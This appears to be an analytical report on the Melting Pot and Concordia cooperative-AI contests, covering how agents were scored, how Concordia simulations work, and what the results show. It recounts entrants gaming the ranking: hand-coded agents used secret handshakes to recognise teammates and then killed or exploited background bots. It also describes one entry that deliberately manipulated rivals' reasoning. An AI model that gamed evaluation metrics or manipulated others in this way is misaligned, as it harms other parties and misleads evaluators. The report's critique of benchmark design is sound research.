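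In Territory, Marlshmallows' agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, so a neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a bot. Agents that met later fired the beam once as a greeting. Since each agent had only eight other players to greet, anyone who fired more than eight times was also a bot. The agents then hunted the bots they could reach, attacking during the delay after a bot fired.

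Trivedi and colleagues looked beyond the ranking and found the results of such methods. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and the pattern was worst among hand-coded entries. In one Territory episode, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory peacefully. Some Territory bots are aggressors, so attacking them may be self-defence, but others do nothing, and the ranking treated both cases alike.

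Focal agents that recognised their teammates didn't always harm the bots. In one Clean Up scenario, the bots would clean once a focal agent had started. The focal agents lined up, identified one another, started the cleaning and then left permanently to eat apples. Trivedi and colleagues don't consider this necessarily anti-social, and it is close to what Agapiou and colleagues had recommended for bots of that kind. But it is a strange way to pass a test of adapting to strangers, because it depends on the focal agents first recognising their teammates.

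The organisers had tagged each scenario with the social skills it demanded, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used these tags to estimate the probability that each submission had each skill, along with its "base chance" of doing well when a scenario demanded none of them. Higher-ranked submissions had a higher base chance, while some lower-ranked ones were better at reciprocity and conventions. The winner's best submission had a base chance of 0.84 and a reciprocity estimate of 0.42. A submission from another team had nearly the same base chance, 0.81, but a reciprocity estimate of 0.82.

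Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams, including some that used learning, gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought no extra reward. Their evidence is weaker than the bots' returns. Some tags applied to only a few scenarios and others were exact duplicates, and the analysis kept only seven of the original 16. They acknowledge that a high base chance may also reflect general competence. Their estimates also come from the focal return, so a high reciprocity figure means that an entry earned well where reciprocity was useful, regardless of how it affected the other players.

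### The organisers' lessons

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that entrants would use reinforcement learning and that learned agents wouldn't exploit the difference between teammates and bots. They write that "teams found loopholes" in the hand-coded entries, which they had not planned for. They concluded that hand-coded rules overfit to the focal return more than learned behaviour did.

But banning hand-coded agents would not have removed the incentive. Tess-v1 rewarded its learning agents for killing in Territory, and MeltingTeam gave up on treating bots differently because the problem was hard, not because it thought the strategy was wrong. More capable learners might discover a secret handshake on their own.

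To avoid lopsided winners, Trivedi and colleagues propose ranking teams by their scores in each substrate. AIcrowd's published rule already averaged the scenarios within a substrate before averaging the four substrates, so the change has to go further, for example by ranking teams separately in each substrate and then combining the ranks. The steady team in the invented example above would then win, with three first places and one second place. Trivedi and colleagues also want more varied scenarios, so that tuning an agent on the public tests helps less with the hidden ones.

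Their remedy for anti-social behaviour is to use several measures of social welfare, with the bots' average return as one possible secondary score. The Territory episode shows why adding up everyone's rewards may not be enough. Suppose three players earn 10 each, and two of them kill the third, a bot, and split its territory. The two now earn 15 each and the bot earns nothing. The total is still 30, so a ranking by total welfare would not penalise the killing. A ranking that used either the worst-off player's welfare or the bot's return would penalise it, because both fall from 10 to 0.

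In 2021, Leibo and colleagues proposed measuring the bots' return, but the contest organisers calculated it only after the ranking was settled. Many of the organisers later ran the 2024 contest. Smith and colleagues describe a score for that contest based on how many agents in a scenario cooperate.

### What the ranking steered

The contest is good evidence that a published scoring formula can shape what outsiders build. Entrants knew the formula and designed for it, and some tuned details as small as the number of beams a teammate could fire. Unlike the 2024 finalists, the 2023 finalists never played with one another, so they could gain only by raising their own focal return, not by mistreating a bot to hold back a rival.

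The contest is weaker evidence that Google DeepMind steered entrants in the direction it wanted. The company's researchers had devised the focal return, the games and the way of making bots, but people from the Cooperative AI Foundation and MIT helped choose what the contest would reward. The foundation told entrants that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to earn a high return, but several entries ranked highly without doing so. The foundation had also wanted differential progress, but the ranking did not distinguish cooperation from exploitation. The foundation's main concern therefore influenced the choice of scenarios but had no direct effect on who won.

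In their description of the NeurIPS session, the organisers, Trivedi and colleagues, said they wanted to learn how current definitions of cooperative intelligence affect the solutions people build. Their later report disclosed the bots' low returns, the killing in Territory and their own mistaken assumption about learning agents, but they also called the contest a success and wrote in the abstract that Melting Pot "measures cooperative intelligence". The results support the narrower claim that it measures how much a group of agents can earn among strangers, and some of the best earners got their returns at the strangers' expense.

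The influence beyond the contest is harder to judge. Entrants had less than three months, and nobody compared their work with what they would otherwise have done. Teams could build almost any agent they liked but had no say in the scoring rule that decided the winner.

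## How Concordia turns cooperation into text

A Concordia agent acts by writing a sentence about what it intends to do, and a language model usually decides what happens as a result. Agents can therefore promise, bargain and threaten, but somebody has to decide which sentences count as cooperation. In Melting Pot, by contrast, agents move around a map and the game's code counts the apples they collect.

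### The loop of attempts and outcomes

In their 2023 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish three kinds of text. An action describes what an agent is trying to do, an event statement records what happened, and an observation describes what an agent noticed. The game master turns actions into event statements, and event statements into observations. An agent can write that it buys every crate in the market, but the purchase happens only if the game master rules that it does.

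Concordia uses ordinary program code to track important quantities, such as money, votes or possessions, so that they don't depend on the game master's memory. These quantities are called "grounded variables". If an agent with three coins tries to pay five, the game master can refuse the payment and tell the agent that its action was invalid. Each experimenter decides which quantities to ground.

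### What an agent consists of

Every agent has a long-term memory, stored as sentences, that includes its observations and usually an invented past. To create that past, Concordia can give a language model an age, a gender and some personality traits, and have it write a life story and then memories from different ages. The full memory would soon be too long for a prompt, so the software retrieves only the memories that seem relevant.

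The agent's components link this memory to its next action. Each component covers one aspect of the agent or its circumstances and outputs its current state as a short text. A planning component, for example, might hold today's plan. Some components query the language model, while others use ordinary code, such as a hunger component that counts calories. These texts form the agent's working memory, which the language model uses to generate the action.

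The simplest example agent has three components, which answer the questions "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" Vezhnevets and colleagues took these questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. None of the questions involves a reward, and Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that such agents don't maximise anything, although they may look like maximisers if they are prompted to behave like economists.

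This changes what an observer can infer from a cooperative act. A Melting Pot agent cleans the river because its training rewarded doing so, directly or indirectly, whereas a Concordia agent may share its apples because people share apples in the stories its language model was trained on. The training data of language models also includes many papers about the prisoner's dilemma, and Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that simply asking a model to play the game isn't a valid experiment. They add that many researchers think a different story with the same incentives can avoid the problem.

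The 2023 paper also gives the process in symbols. Let $\mathbf{m}$ be an agent's long-term memory, $\mathbf{z}$ the texts of its components, and $p$ the language model, which assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt. Each $f$ is a formatting function that assembles a prompt. At time $t$, the software updates component $i$ and chooses the action $a$ by sampling from the model:

$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t)) \qquad\qquad a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$$

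The game master has a memory and components too. With $\mathbf{w}$ for the texts of its components, it samples an event statement $e$ and then an observation $o$ for each player $j$ who would have noticed the event:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{w}_t), a_t) \qquad\qquad o^j_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{w}_{t+1}))$$

The agents and their world therefore run on the same operation. Each step involves chance, so when a researcher repeats a scenario, the same agent may behave differently, and the game master may judge the same behaviour differently.

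Concordia's intermediate texts are readable, which is an advantage over Melting Pot's neural networks. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that an auditor check whether each action was reasonable given the component texts. If an action was unreasonable, the fault lies in the language model; otherwise, the problem is in the components. They acknowledge that this check doesn't explain what happens inside the model during a single query.

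### A bargaining turn between two merchants

This example is invented, though haggling over fruit was one of the games in the 2024 contest. Nora has a crate of apples that cost her 2 coins. Tom has 6 coins and could resell the crate for 5, so any price between 2 and 5 would benefit both of them.

1. The game master sends Nora an observation: Tom has come to her stall and wants apples.
2. The software adds this to her memory and retrieves a related one, that Tom bought from her last autumn and paid on time.
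3. Her components update. The situation is a regular customer who wants to haggle, Nora is careful with money but likes to keep her customers, and a trader like that would start a little high.
4. The language model receives these texts, along with a question about what Nora does next, and writes that she offers the crate for 4 coins.
5. The game master checks that she still has the crate, records the offer as an event and sends Tom an observation of it.
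6. Tom's components go through the same process. The game master asks him to accept or reject, and he accepts. Program code moves 4 coins to Nora and the crate to Tom.

Nora has gained 2 coins and Tom will gain 1 when he resells the apples.

Concordia lets the game master ask for a free description, a choice from a list or a number. If the question in the last step had been open-ended, Tom might have written that he would gladly pay 4 if Nora added some pears. The game master would then have had to classify this as an acceptance, a refusal or a new offer, and a different game master might have classified it differently.

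Agents can also bargain fluently while getting the arithmetic wrong. In one contest transcript that Smith and colleagues quote, a merchant called Maeve tells a buyer that she paid two coins each for her slightly bruised apples. She then asks for one and a half, and later for one and a quarter. If she really paid two, she would lose money at either price. The organisers had a language model summarise her behaviour, and it credited her with "adaptability, patience, and cooperative intent".

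### The formal account in the contest paper

Smith and colleagues define a focal agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, as

$$\pi \equiv \text{LLM}(f(o))$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes, $f$ is the scaffolding and LLM is the language model. The scaffolding can do calculations, enforce logical rules and query the model more than once. Contestants submitted only $f$ and all the agents used the same model, so entries could differ only in their scaffolding.

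A substrate is a "partially observable stochastic game without rewards":

$$E = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{A}, p \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations the players might receive, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions they might take. Unlike in the 2023 paper, $p$ here gives the probability of each next state and set of observations, given the current state and everyone's actions. "Partially observable" means that players don't know the whole state. Tom, for example, doesn't know what Nora paid for the crate.

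The usual definition of such a game also has a reward function for each player. Without one, the substrate specifies what happens when Tom hands over 4 coins but not how good that is for anybody. This fits the 2023 paper, in which Vezhnevets and colleagues criticise game theory for requiring a modeller to write down all the payoffs in advance. A contest still has to rank its entrants, so Smith and colleagues needed another way to score them.

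### Counting cooperators instead of coins

They solved this by sorting the players' possible strategies beforehand into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. They took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who simplified many social problems to a choice between two options, such as whether a hockey player wears a helmet. A scenario's score is the proportion of its players, including the background players, who follow jointly cooperative strategies.

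This score differs from Melting Pot's focal return. In the constructed Clean Up example, Population A earned more per agent than Population B by leaving the cleaning to the five bots. If cleaning counts as the cooperative strategy, five of the seven players cooperate when A visits and all seven do when B visits, so B ranks first under the new score. That score also credits an agent for persuading others to cooperate, even if the agent earns nothing extra.

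Smith and colleagues give another reason to count cooperators. Adding up players' rewards, as the Melting Pot organisers did to measure social welfare, assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to everyone. Philosophers and economists have long disputed such comparisons between people, and counting cooperators doesn't require them.

But the count leaves out who gains what. The table shows both methods applied to Nora and Tom, assuming the organiser defines cooperation as reaching a deal that benefits them both.

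| Outcome | Nora's gain | Tom's gain | Joint gain | Players cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sale at 4 coins** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 2 |
| **Sale at 2.5 coins** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 of 2 |
| **No sale** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

A ranking by Nora's reward would favour an agent that bargains hard, while a ranking by cooperation would count the two sales equally. The last row shows a different weakness, because Nora's score would suffer even if Tom refused every price above 1 coin and she could not have made a deal without losing money. In visitor mode, most of a focal agent's score depends on what the background players do.

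Smith and colleagues try to prevent such unfairness through their choice of scenarios. They describe most of these as "cooperation-eliciting", meaning that a focal agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. They based the background players on familiar human types, such as the naive altruist, the stubborn person and the conditional cooperator.

The contest seems to have departed from this scheme in practice. In the appendix to the same paper, Smith and colleagues say they assigned cooperation scores "based on individual returns", and that each environment had a reward model, based on a language model, that scored the outcomes. The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025) also repeatedly mention components that calculate players' payoffs. One of them uses Schelling diagrams, which show how much a cooperator and a defector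 would each earn, depending on how many others cooperate.

The formal substrate therefore has no rewards, but the contest software did. Individual returns bring back Melting Pot's central difficulty, that an agent might score higher by exploiting its partners. Smith and colleagues say that defecting "typically" reduced both an agent's own performance and social welfare, so the quality of the scoring depends on the scenarios.

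### Which choices belong to the organiser

Whether a strategy counts as cooperative depends on point of view. In one contest game, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, and a worker who stays on the job while others strike counts as defecting. From the boss's side, the strikers are the ones who have stopped cooperating. The organisers' choice to treat solidarity among workers as cooperation is reasonable, but nothing in the language model or the simulation requires it.

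A builder can also influence a simulation more subtly, through the game master's judgement. The prompt affects that judgement, and version 1.7.0 of Concordia included a new one meant to make the game master equivocate less often. Controlling what players find out matters too. The game master has access to the price Nora paid for her apples, and a language model that writes Tom's observations might reveal it to him. In version 2.4.0, Google DeepMind added an option to stop the language model from generating observations, to prevent such leaks.

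Even the order of play can change the problem. A skipper who knows whether the other boat has held back faces a different choice from one who must decide without knowing. In the original version of Concordia, players acted one at a time, in random order, within each step, and the builder chose whether the clock advanced after each player or after all of them.

Whoever runs Concordia also chooses the language model. The contest used Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Smith and colleagues also considered Llama and Mistral models, but report that Gemma performed best for its cost. Giving everyone the same model kept richer teams from buying an advantage. Smith and colleagues name only Gemma as necessary to reproduce the results, which implies that it ran the game master as well as the players. If so, a confused result could come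 from the agent, its opponent or the game master, all of which relied on the same model.

### What a user can replace

Outside a contest, users can make almost all of these choices themselves, including which language model to use. According to the project's introductory page, *A library for generative social simulation*, Concordia also needs a text embedder, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that the software can find memories with similar meanings. Users can write their own components and submit them to a special folder of the main library.

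In their paper on version 2.0.0, the July 2025 redesign, Vezhnevets and colleagues call both game masters and players "entities", which are named containers for components. An entity can have any number of context components, which supply information, but only one acting component, which decides what the entity does. A researcher can replace the acting component and leave the rest unchanged to see how a different decision method affects behaviour.

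They also introduced "prefabs", ready-made sets of components that a user can copy and adjust, and put the order of play into a separate part called an engine. A sequential engine has players take turns, as in a conversation. A simultaneous engine collects everyone's actions before anything happens, as in a market where traders submit their bids at the same time. The aim was to separate the role of the engineer, who writes new components, from that of the designer, who combines existing ones. For example, a designer studying forgetful but dutiful merchants would give Nora a weaker memory component and a stronger one for social norms.

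This division of labour still leaves users with a lot of code to write. United Nations University, which has built a form-based interface for Concordia, counts 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python in standard examples with two to four agents, and up to 1,600 in examples with a custom game master and payoffs. The university has an interest in making hand-coding look laborious, but its figures suggest that replacing the game master and payoffs takes programming skill as well as permission to change the code.

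Contestants had much less freedom than ordinary users. They could design their agents' scaffolding, but the rules fixed the model, the game master and the scoring, and limited how often an agent could query the model at each step. Google DeepMind had added a wrapper for this kind of limit, which replaces the model with one that does nothing once the agent has used up its calls.

### Releases and upkeep

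Concordia has changed faster than Melting Pot. The table lists the releases most relevant to the contest and the redesign.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| **1.7.0** | 3 September 2024 | Substrates and scenarios, scripts for ranking contest agents, the haggling game |
| **1.8.9** | 25 November 2024 | Updated scripts for the contest's evaluation phase |
| **2.0.0** | 4 July 2025 | Game masters as entities, prefabs, two engines, saved checkpoints |
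| **2.1.0** | 18 August 2025 | A marketplace component, simulations that follow a strict script |
| **2.2.0** | 12 January 2026 | Python 3.12 or later required, more questionnaire tools |
| **2.3.0** | 4 February 2026 | All deprecated files deleted, separate language models for players and game master |
| **2.4.0** | 6 March 2026 | An engine that lets players act at any time, image generation, a visual interface |

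The first entry shows that the cooperation benchmark arrived late. Concordia had existed for nine months before its developers added the distinction between substrates and scenarios that Melting Pot had used since 2021. They were still repairing and changing the software while contestants worked on their agents. On 8 October 2024, they changed how a common memory component selects memories and warned that many agents might behave differently as a result. Later that month, they fixed a bug that crashed the payoff component when an agent's action contained a colon followed by a space.

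A fault fixed in version 2.3.0 of Concordia could alter results without stopping the simulation. The game master's memory could treat identical actions in different rounds as duplicates and discard the later one, so the game master sometimes used out-of-date information. If a player cooperated, defected and then cooperated again in exactly the same words, the game master could miss the return to cooperation and act on the defection, which would be a serious error in a study of forgiveness. Google DeepMind does not state which earlier versions had this fault.

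A small group does most of the maintenance. Ecosyste.ms' *gdm-concordia* counted 885 changes in 2025 by 27 contributors, one of them an automated program. Joel Leibo, Sasha Vezhnevets, John Agapiou and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán made 807 of the changes, or 91%. Agapiou and colleagues list the same four people as equal contributors to Melting Pot 2.0. Outsiders also get changes accepted, and two of the occasional contributors appear to have been contest participants, but the people who decide how Concordia develops are largely those who designed the earlier Melting Pot benchmark.

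Concordia's open licence (Apache 2.0) lets anyone copy and modify its code. Silisocs, a social simulator that began as a modified copy, eventually abandoned Concordia's basic structure because it made the code harder to install, extend and explain, according to the project's *Concordia Migration Log*.

### Whether the contest still runs

Smith and colleagues recommended version 1.8.9 for repeating the contest and supplied the submitted agents in a zip file. A researcher would add those files to the "agent factory", which assembled agents in the old software, and run them with the same Gemma model.

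The agents almost certainly won't work unchanged in the current version. Version 2.0.0 replaced factories with prefabs, changed how components use memory and required every component to have new functions for saving and restoring its state. Google DeepMind marked the old files as deprecated, kept them for seven months and deleted them in version 2.3.0. Testing a 2024 agent against a 2026 one requires rewriting one of them first.

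The archived version should still run if the researcher can recreate a software environment from 2024. It requires a particular release of pandas, a common data-analysis package, though the developers removed this restriction in the next version. The contest's software accessed Gemma through a commercial service, which may not offer the model indefinitely. Google has published the model's weights, however, so a researcher can also run it on their own hardware. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun since the redesign.

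## The 2024 Concordia contest

Each team in the 2024 contest built one language-model agent that had to bargain, keep promises and deal with strangers in situations its designers could not see in advance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for entries, *Concordia Contest 2024*, lists 14 organisers. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, three worked at the foundation, and four were researchers with ties to MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London.

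The contest's main goal, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's results page, *Concordia Contest*, was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models. The second was to find out which agent designs cooperate best. The foundation began recruiting before the contest opened, with a weekend hackathon it ran with Apart Research, an AI safety group. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from CBMM, an MIT research centre, advertised $2,000 in hackathon prizes, $10,000 for the contest, and an invitation for top performers to co-author the report.

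### Five social situations

The organisers wrote five substrates. Before the contest, they also tagged each one with the skills they expected it to demand.

| Substrate | What the players do | Tagged skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Reality Show** | Discuss strategy, then commit to a move in short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, calculation, convention following, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
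| **Pub Coordination** | Agree on a pub with friends who prefer different ones, when some pubs may be closed | Persuasion, coordination, hidden information, social networks |
| **Haggling** | Negotiate fruit prices over several rounds, with two to four merchants | Negotiation, calculation |
| **Labor Collective Action** | Decide each day whether to work or strike for higher wages | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
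| **State Formation** | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders, and get the villagers to support it | Persuasion, negotiation |

Contestants submitted only scaffolding, and the same scaffolding had to work in all five simulations. The organisers gave each character a life history that the contestants never saw, so an agent might have to play a village elder in one simulation and a striking worker in another. The rules also banned outside tools and databases.

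Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open Google model that Smith and colleagues chose because it was cheap and would keep richer teams from buying an advantage. Differences in score therefore come from the scaffolding or from chance, but the contest can't show how much better the same scaffolding would do with a stronger model.

In a survey after the contest, participants complained that the organisers had changed the shared evaluation model partway through, which made earlier scores a poor guide to later ones.

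### Held-out tests and Elo ratings

During development, from mid-September to mid-November, teams could submit an agent once a day and get a score on public scenarios, where the background players were all inclined to cooperate. For the evaluation, the organisers wrote 14 held-out scenarios with different times, places, numbers of players and background populations. They included some uncooperative background players to test whether an agent could also protect itself when it had no good opportunity to cooperate.

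The call for entries had promised a ranking by average returns. Smith and colleagues instead relied mainly on Elo ratings, the system used in chess, because random variations in the substrates made raw scores hard to compare. In the standard version, if agents $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of wins for $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each comparison, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. The entries did not play against each other in the held-out tests, so a "win" there presumably meant a higher score on the same scenario.

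The top entry reached an Elo rating of 1588 and the fifth 1562. On the chess scale, a 26-point gap means the leader would win about 54% of comparisons. Elo also ignores the size of a win. This prevents a specialist from coming first through very high scores in one or two games, as could happen under the 2023 rule, but it gives a slightly better agent the same credit as a far better one.

### Five successes or fifteen

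The contest had 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts. Twenty-five teams entered a final agent. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario, the average agent scored 0.426. The average was above 0.5 in several scenarios and close to 0.9 in one.

Reaching the theoretical maximum of 1 may require goodwill from everybody, and some background players were designed to be stubborn, so even an excellent negotiator could fall short. The score of 0.426 is therefore not the share of chances to cooperate that the agents took. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is considerable room for improvement, which is probably right, but the score doesn't measure how much better any agent could have done.

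The organisers published two different counts of successful entries. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports on its results page that 15 submissions beat the best of the baseline agents, which the organisers supplied for comparison. Smith and colleagues report that only five did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent".

Both counts can be correct. The rational agent, which served as the baseline, came 16th of 26 in the Elo ranking, behind 15 of the 25 entries. The entry just above it led by 3 points, 1480 to 1477, which could easily be luck. Smith and colleagues got the lower count by fitting a statistical model that allows for some scenarios being harder than others. In that model, five entries were clearly better than the baseline, and most of the rest were either similar to it or significantly worse.

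Five is the better measure of what the scaffolding achieved, because the number of entries above the baseline also depends on the ranking method. Smith and colleagues re-ranked the entries with four voting-based methods, which treat the scenarios or individual runs as voters choosing among agents. These methods placed 13 to 15 entries strictly above the rational agent. Most teams spent weeks on their agents without reliably improving on the rational agent, which came with the contest.

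### The final

The five best entries then played with one another and with the rational agent, in what Smith and colleagues describe as a final of six agents. The sixth-place entry did not take part.

| Agent | Approach | Elo in held-out tests (place) | Elo in final (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **taehun_cgcal** | Look for common ground without forgetting its own profit | 1564 (4) | 1561 (1) |
| **fluffyagent_v16** | Infer what the others want, then ask for advice based on game theory | 1577 (2) | 1538 (2) |
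| **hgyun_loss_aversion_agent** | Give each action a loss score from 0 to 10 and choose the lowest expected loss | 1562 (5) | 1533 (3) |
| **super_agent** | Consider each player's state of mind and avoid risk | 1566 (3) | 1476 (4) |
| **rational_agent** | Organisers' baseline | 1477 (16) | 1459 (5) |
| **MegaMind** | Pick an "expert" personality to counter the others | 1588 (1) | 1433 (6) |

Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won with an agent that had come fourth in the held-out tests. MegaMind, which had come first in those tests and beaten the baseline by 111 points, finished last in the final, below the baseline. The voting-based methods give the same top three as Elo in the final but rank MegaMind fourth, so its fall to last place is partly due to the rating system.

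The change in order still suggests that an agent can do well among the organisers' background players but badly among other contestants' agents. MegaMind's design might explain its fall, since a personality that counters a predictable character could fail against an agent that adapts. Smith and colleagues did not test this explanation. With only six agents, each one's result also depends heavily on which five others qualified.

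All three winners competed alone, and none worked at a large AI company. In this respect, the shared model seems to have worked as intended. But in the survey, 14 of the 20 teams that replied felt held back by a lack of computing power, even though contestants had received $33,000 in computing support through Google DeepMind's sponsorship.

### When a rival's loss is a gain

When organisers rank contestants who play each other, as in a final, a contestant can move up by lowering a rival's score. Tests with fixed bots don't create this incentive. Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon University described it in July 2026 in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. He imagines a tournament in which players occasionally get the chance to secretly take 100 points away from an opponent without losing any themselves. Players who only want points have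 no reason to do it, but those who want a high rank always do, and would even give up a few of their own points for the chance.

Suppose two finalists, Nora and Tom, are merchants haggling over apples. The apples cost Nora 2 coins, and Tom can resell them for 5 but will pay at most 2.5. A sale at that price earns Nora 0.5 coins and Tom 2.5. Nora should sell if she wants coins, but she should refuse if she wants to finish above Tom, because a sale would put her 2 coins behind him and no sale would leave them level. A ranking meant to find the best cooperator then rewards her for rejecting a deal that would benefit them both.

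Oesterheld proposes splitting the contestants at random into groups A and B. Everyone in A plays only with members of B, and the organisers rank each group separately. Contestants then can't improve their rank by harming an opponent, because they never play with anyone they are ranked against.

The scheme makes the measurement less precise because each agent faces fewer opponents. Oesterheld calculates that with 40 entrants, each would face 19 opponents instead of 39 (an even split would give 20). The scheme also works only if outsiders respect it. If the organisers publish the agents, anybody can run a tournament with all of them and announce an overall winner, which brings the incentive back. Publishing less would help, but it would prevent other researchers from learning how close the results were.

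Oesterheld uses Melting Pot as an example of a suitable environment and does not discuss the Concordia contest, but the argument applies to the contest's final. The finalists' agents played each other and were ranked by relative performance. The small field makes the problem worse because all the agents were competing for the same three prizes, whereas a randomly chosen opponent in a large tournament is unlikely to be a close rival. If a win in the final meant outscoring another agent in the same simulation, each of those comparisons was a game of pure conflict, even when the scenario was about villages and alliances.

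Smith and colleagues' formal protocol counts cooperators. Scoring the contest that way would have avoided this, because two finalists in the same simulation would get the same score and neither could gain by hurting the other. The contest software instead used individual returns, which can differ between players.

The contest gave entrants an incentive for spite, but there is no evidence that this decided the result. Contestants had to finish their agents before they knew who would reach the final, and an agent that treated everyone as a rival would probably have done poorly in the held-out tests. Cha's description of the winning agent doesn't suggest a spiteful strategy, and Smith and colleagues don't report testing for one.

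Oesterheld's remedy would not have worked well on this scale, because splitting five entries would have left each with two or three opponents. A more practical version would have placed the finalists among agents from the 20 eliminated teams. The finalists would still have faced unfamiliar agents built by other people, but they could not have improved their rank by harming them.

The argument does not apply to the held-out tests or to any part of the 2023 contest, because background players are not ranked. Contestants may still exploit them for their own gain, as some did in 2023, but harming a background player without gaining from it does not improve a contestant's rank.

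### Where the agents struggled

Smith and colleagues used the skill tags to estimate what made a scenario difficult. They found that requiring agents to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the benchmark works, since a test of cooperation should be harder when it demands more cooperative skill.

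The estimates do not cleanly isolate individual skills. Of the five substrates, only Haggling lacks the persuasion tag, so if the held-out scenarios kept the tags of their substrates, the persuasion penalty largely reflects the difference between haggling over fruit and the other four substrates. Only Reality Show has the convention-following tag and only Pub Coordination has the coordination tag, so the figures cannot separate those skills from anything else that made these two substrates hard. For example, the theoretical maximum may have been easier to approach in some substrates than in others.

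Smith and colleagues also estimated each agent's abilities from its pattern of scores, much as Tešić and colleagues had done for the 2023 contest. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the top agents from the rational agent, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The paper shows these profiles only for agents where the method predicted scores on unused data reasonably well. For some of the others, every prediction method the team tried did worse than guessing the agent's average score. The persuasion finding is plausible, but it relies on the same tags and on a selected group of agents.

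Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise the transcripts and rate traits such as fairness and empathy. Common failures included losing track of the task, acting selfishly and contradicting earlier intentions. Contestants also reported a mismatch between what their agents promised and did. But the summaries were generous, and one praised the "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent" of Ivy Mossheart, a merchant who never reached a deal.

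Some agents tried to recognise allies. Sherlock, which looked for likely colluders and changed its strategy when it found them, came 23rd. Secret AIgent, which tried to detect copies of itself, came 20th. Recognising allies had helped the hand-coded agents of 2023, but it evidently brought little advantage here, perhaps because it is harder to do reliably in conversation than with an agreed sequence of moves.

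### Persuasion and differential progress

The importance of persuasion is awkward for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Under its policy of differential progress, the foundation favors skills that reliably raise social welfare over dual-use skills, which can also be used to harm others. Persuasion looks clearly dual-use. A worker who can persuade colleagues to join a strike that benefits them all can probably also persuade them to join one that doesn't.

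The Cooperative AI Foundation's own *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course, supports this view. It describes "essentially all the capabilities that provide influence over others" as dual-use, including punishment, which extortionists need as much as groups upholding norms do. It recommends great care in advancing such skills until researchers can be confident that AI systems have the right goals. These skills include persuasion and norm enforcement, two of the weaknesses that Smith and colleagues want future agents to overcome.

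The organisers tried to make their persuasion tag harmless by defining it as convincing others "through reasoned dialogue" while "maintaining cooperative intent". That definition excludes lies and threats, but nobody checked for them. The ability estimates are based on scores, which don't show whether an agent argued honestly. For example, a labour organiser who falsely claims that the boss is about to give in may get as many workers to strike as one who tells the truth.

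At least one team openly chose manipulation. It described its entry, peace_agent, as an "adversarial strategy" that repeated other agents' statements in altered form to confuse their reasoning. The team also called the contest a "zero-sum competitive environment", nearly the opposite of what the organisers intended. The published rankings list no agent under that name, so it isn't clear whether the approach worked.

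Some reasonable arguments support the organisers. Differential progress is about relative speed, so research can advance a dual-use skill somewhat if it advances safer ones more. Measuring a skill is also different from improving it, and limiting manipulation by AI systems requires some way to detect it. It is also hard to imagine strangers cooperating if they could never change each other's minds.

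But the contest ranked agents and offered prizes, which encouraged contestants to improve whatever raised their scores. The skills announced in *The Concordia Contest*, the organisers' NeurIPS description of the event, included promise-keeping, negotiation, reciprocity, reputation, partner choice, compromise and sanctioning, but not persuasion. Most of these skills don't appear among the tags, so the results can't show whether, for example, the winners were better at keeping promises, which more plausibly raises welfare reliably than persuasion does.

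The contest suggests that persuasive agents did better, but it does not show that they were better for others to deal with. It did not provide the rigorous measure of differential progress that Jesse Clifton, one of its organisers, had called for in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar. A fairer test would pair each scenario with a version in which the same persuasion would harm the listener, and credit only agents that persuade in the first and hold back in the second.

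### From a small model to those of 2026

Smith and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only one model, which sometimes failed to produce meaningful text. Their 14 held-out scenarios cover a small part of social life and use only written language, without gestures, tone of voice or images. Several contestants reported much higher scores in development than in the evaluation, which may mean they had fitted their agents to the public scenarios.

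The drop could have causes other than overfitting. The public scenarios had only cooperative background players, but some held-out scenarios included uncooperative ones. An agent that trusted everyone could therefore lose points even if its designer had never tuned it to a particular scenario. The organisers changed the setting and the other players' behaviour at the same time, so the results can't show which change lowered scores more.

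Some current research still uses the same model family. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, a Concordia study from April 2026, ran all its simulations on Gemma 2. The failures that contestants met in 2024 are still a useful warning for such work, but evidence on newer models points to large differences that nobody could have predicted from the contest.

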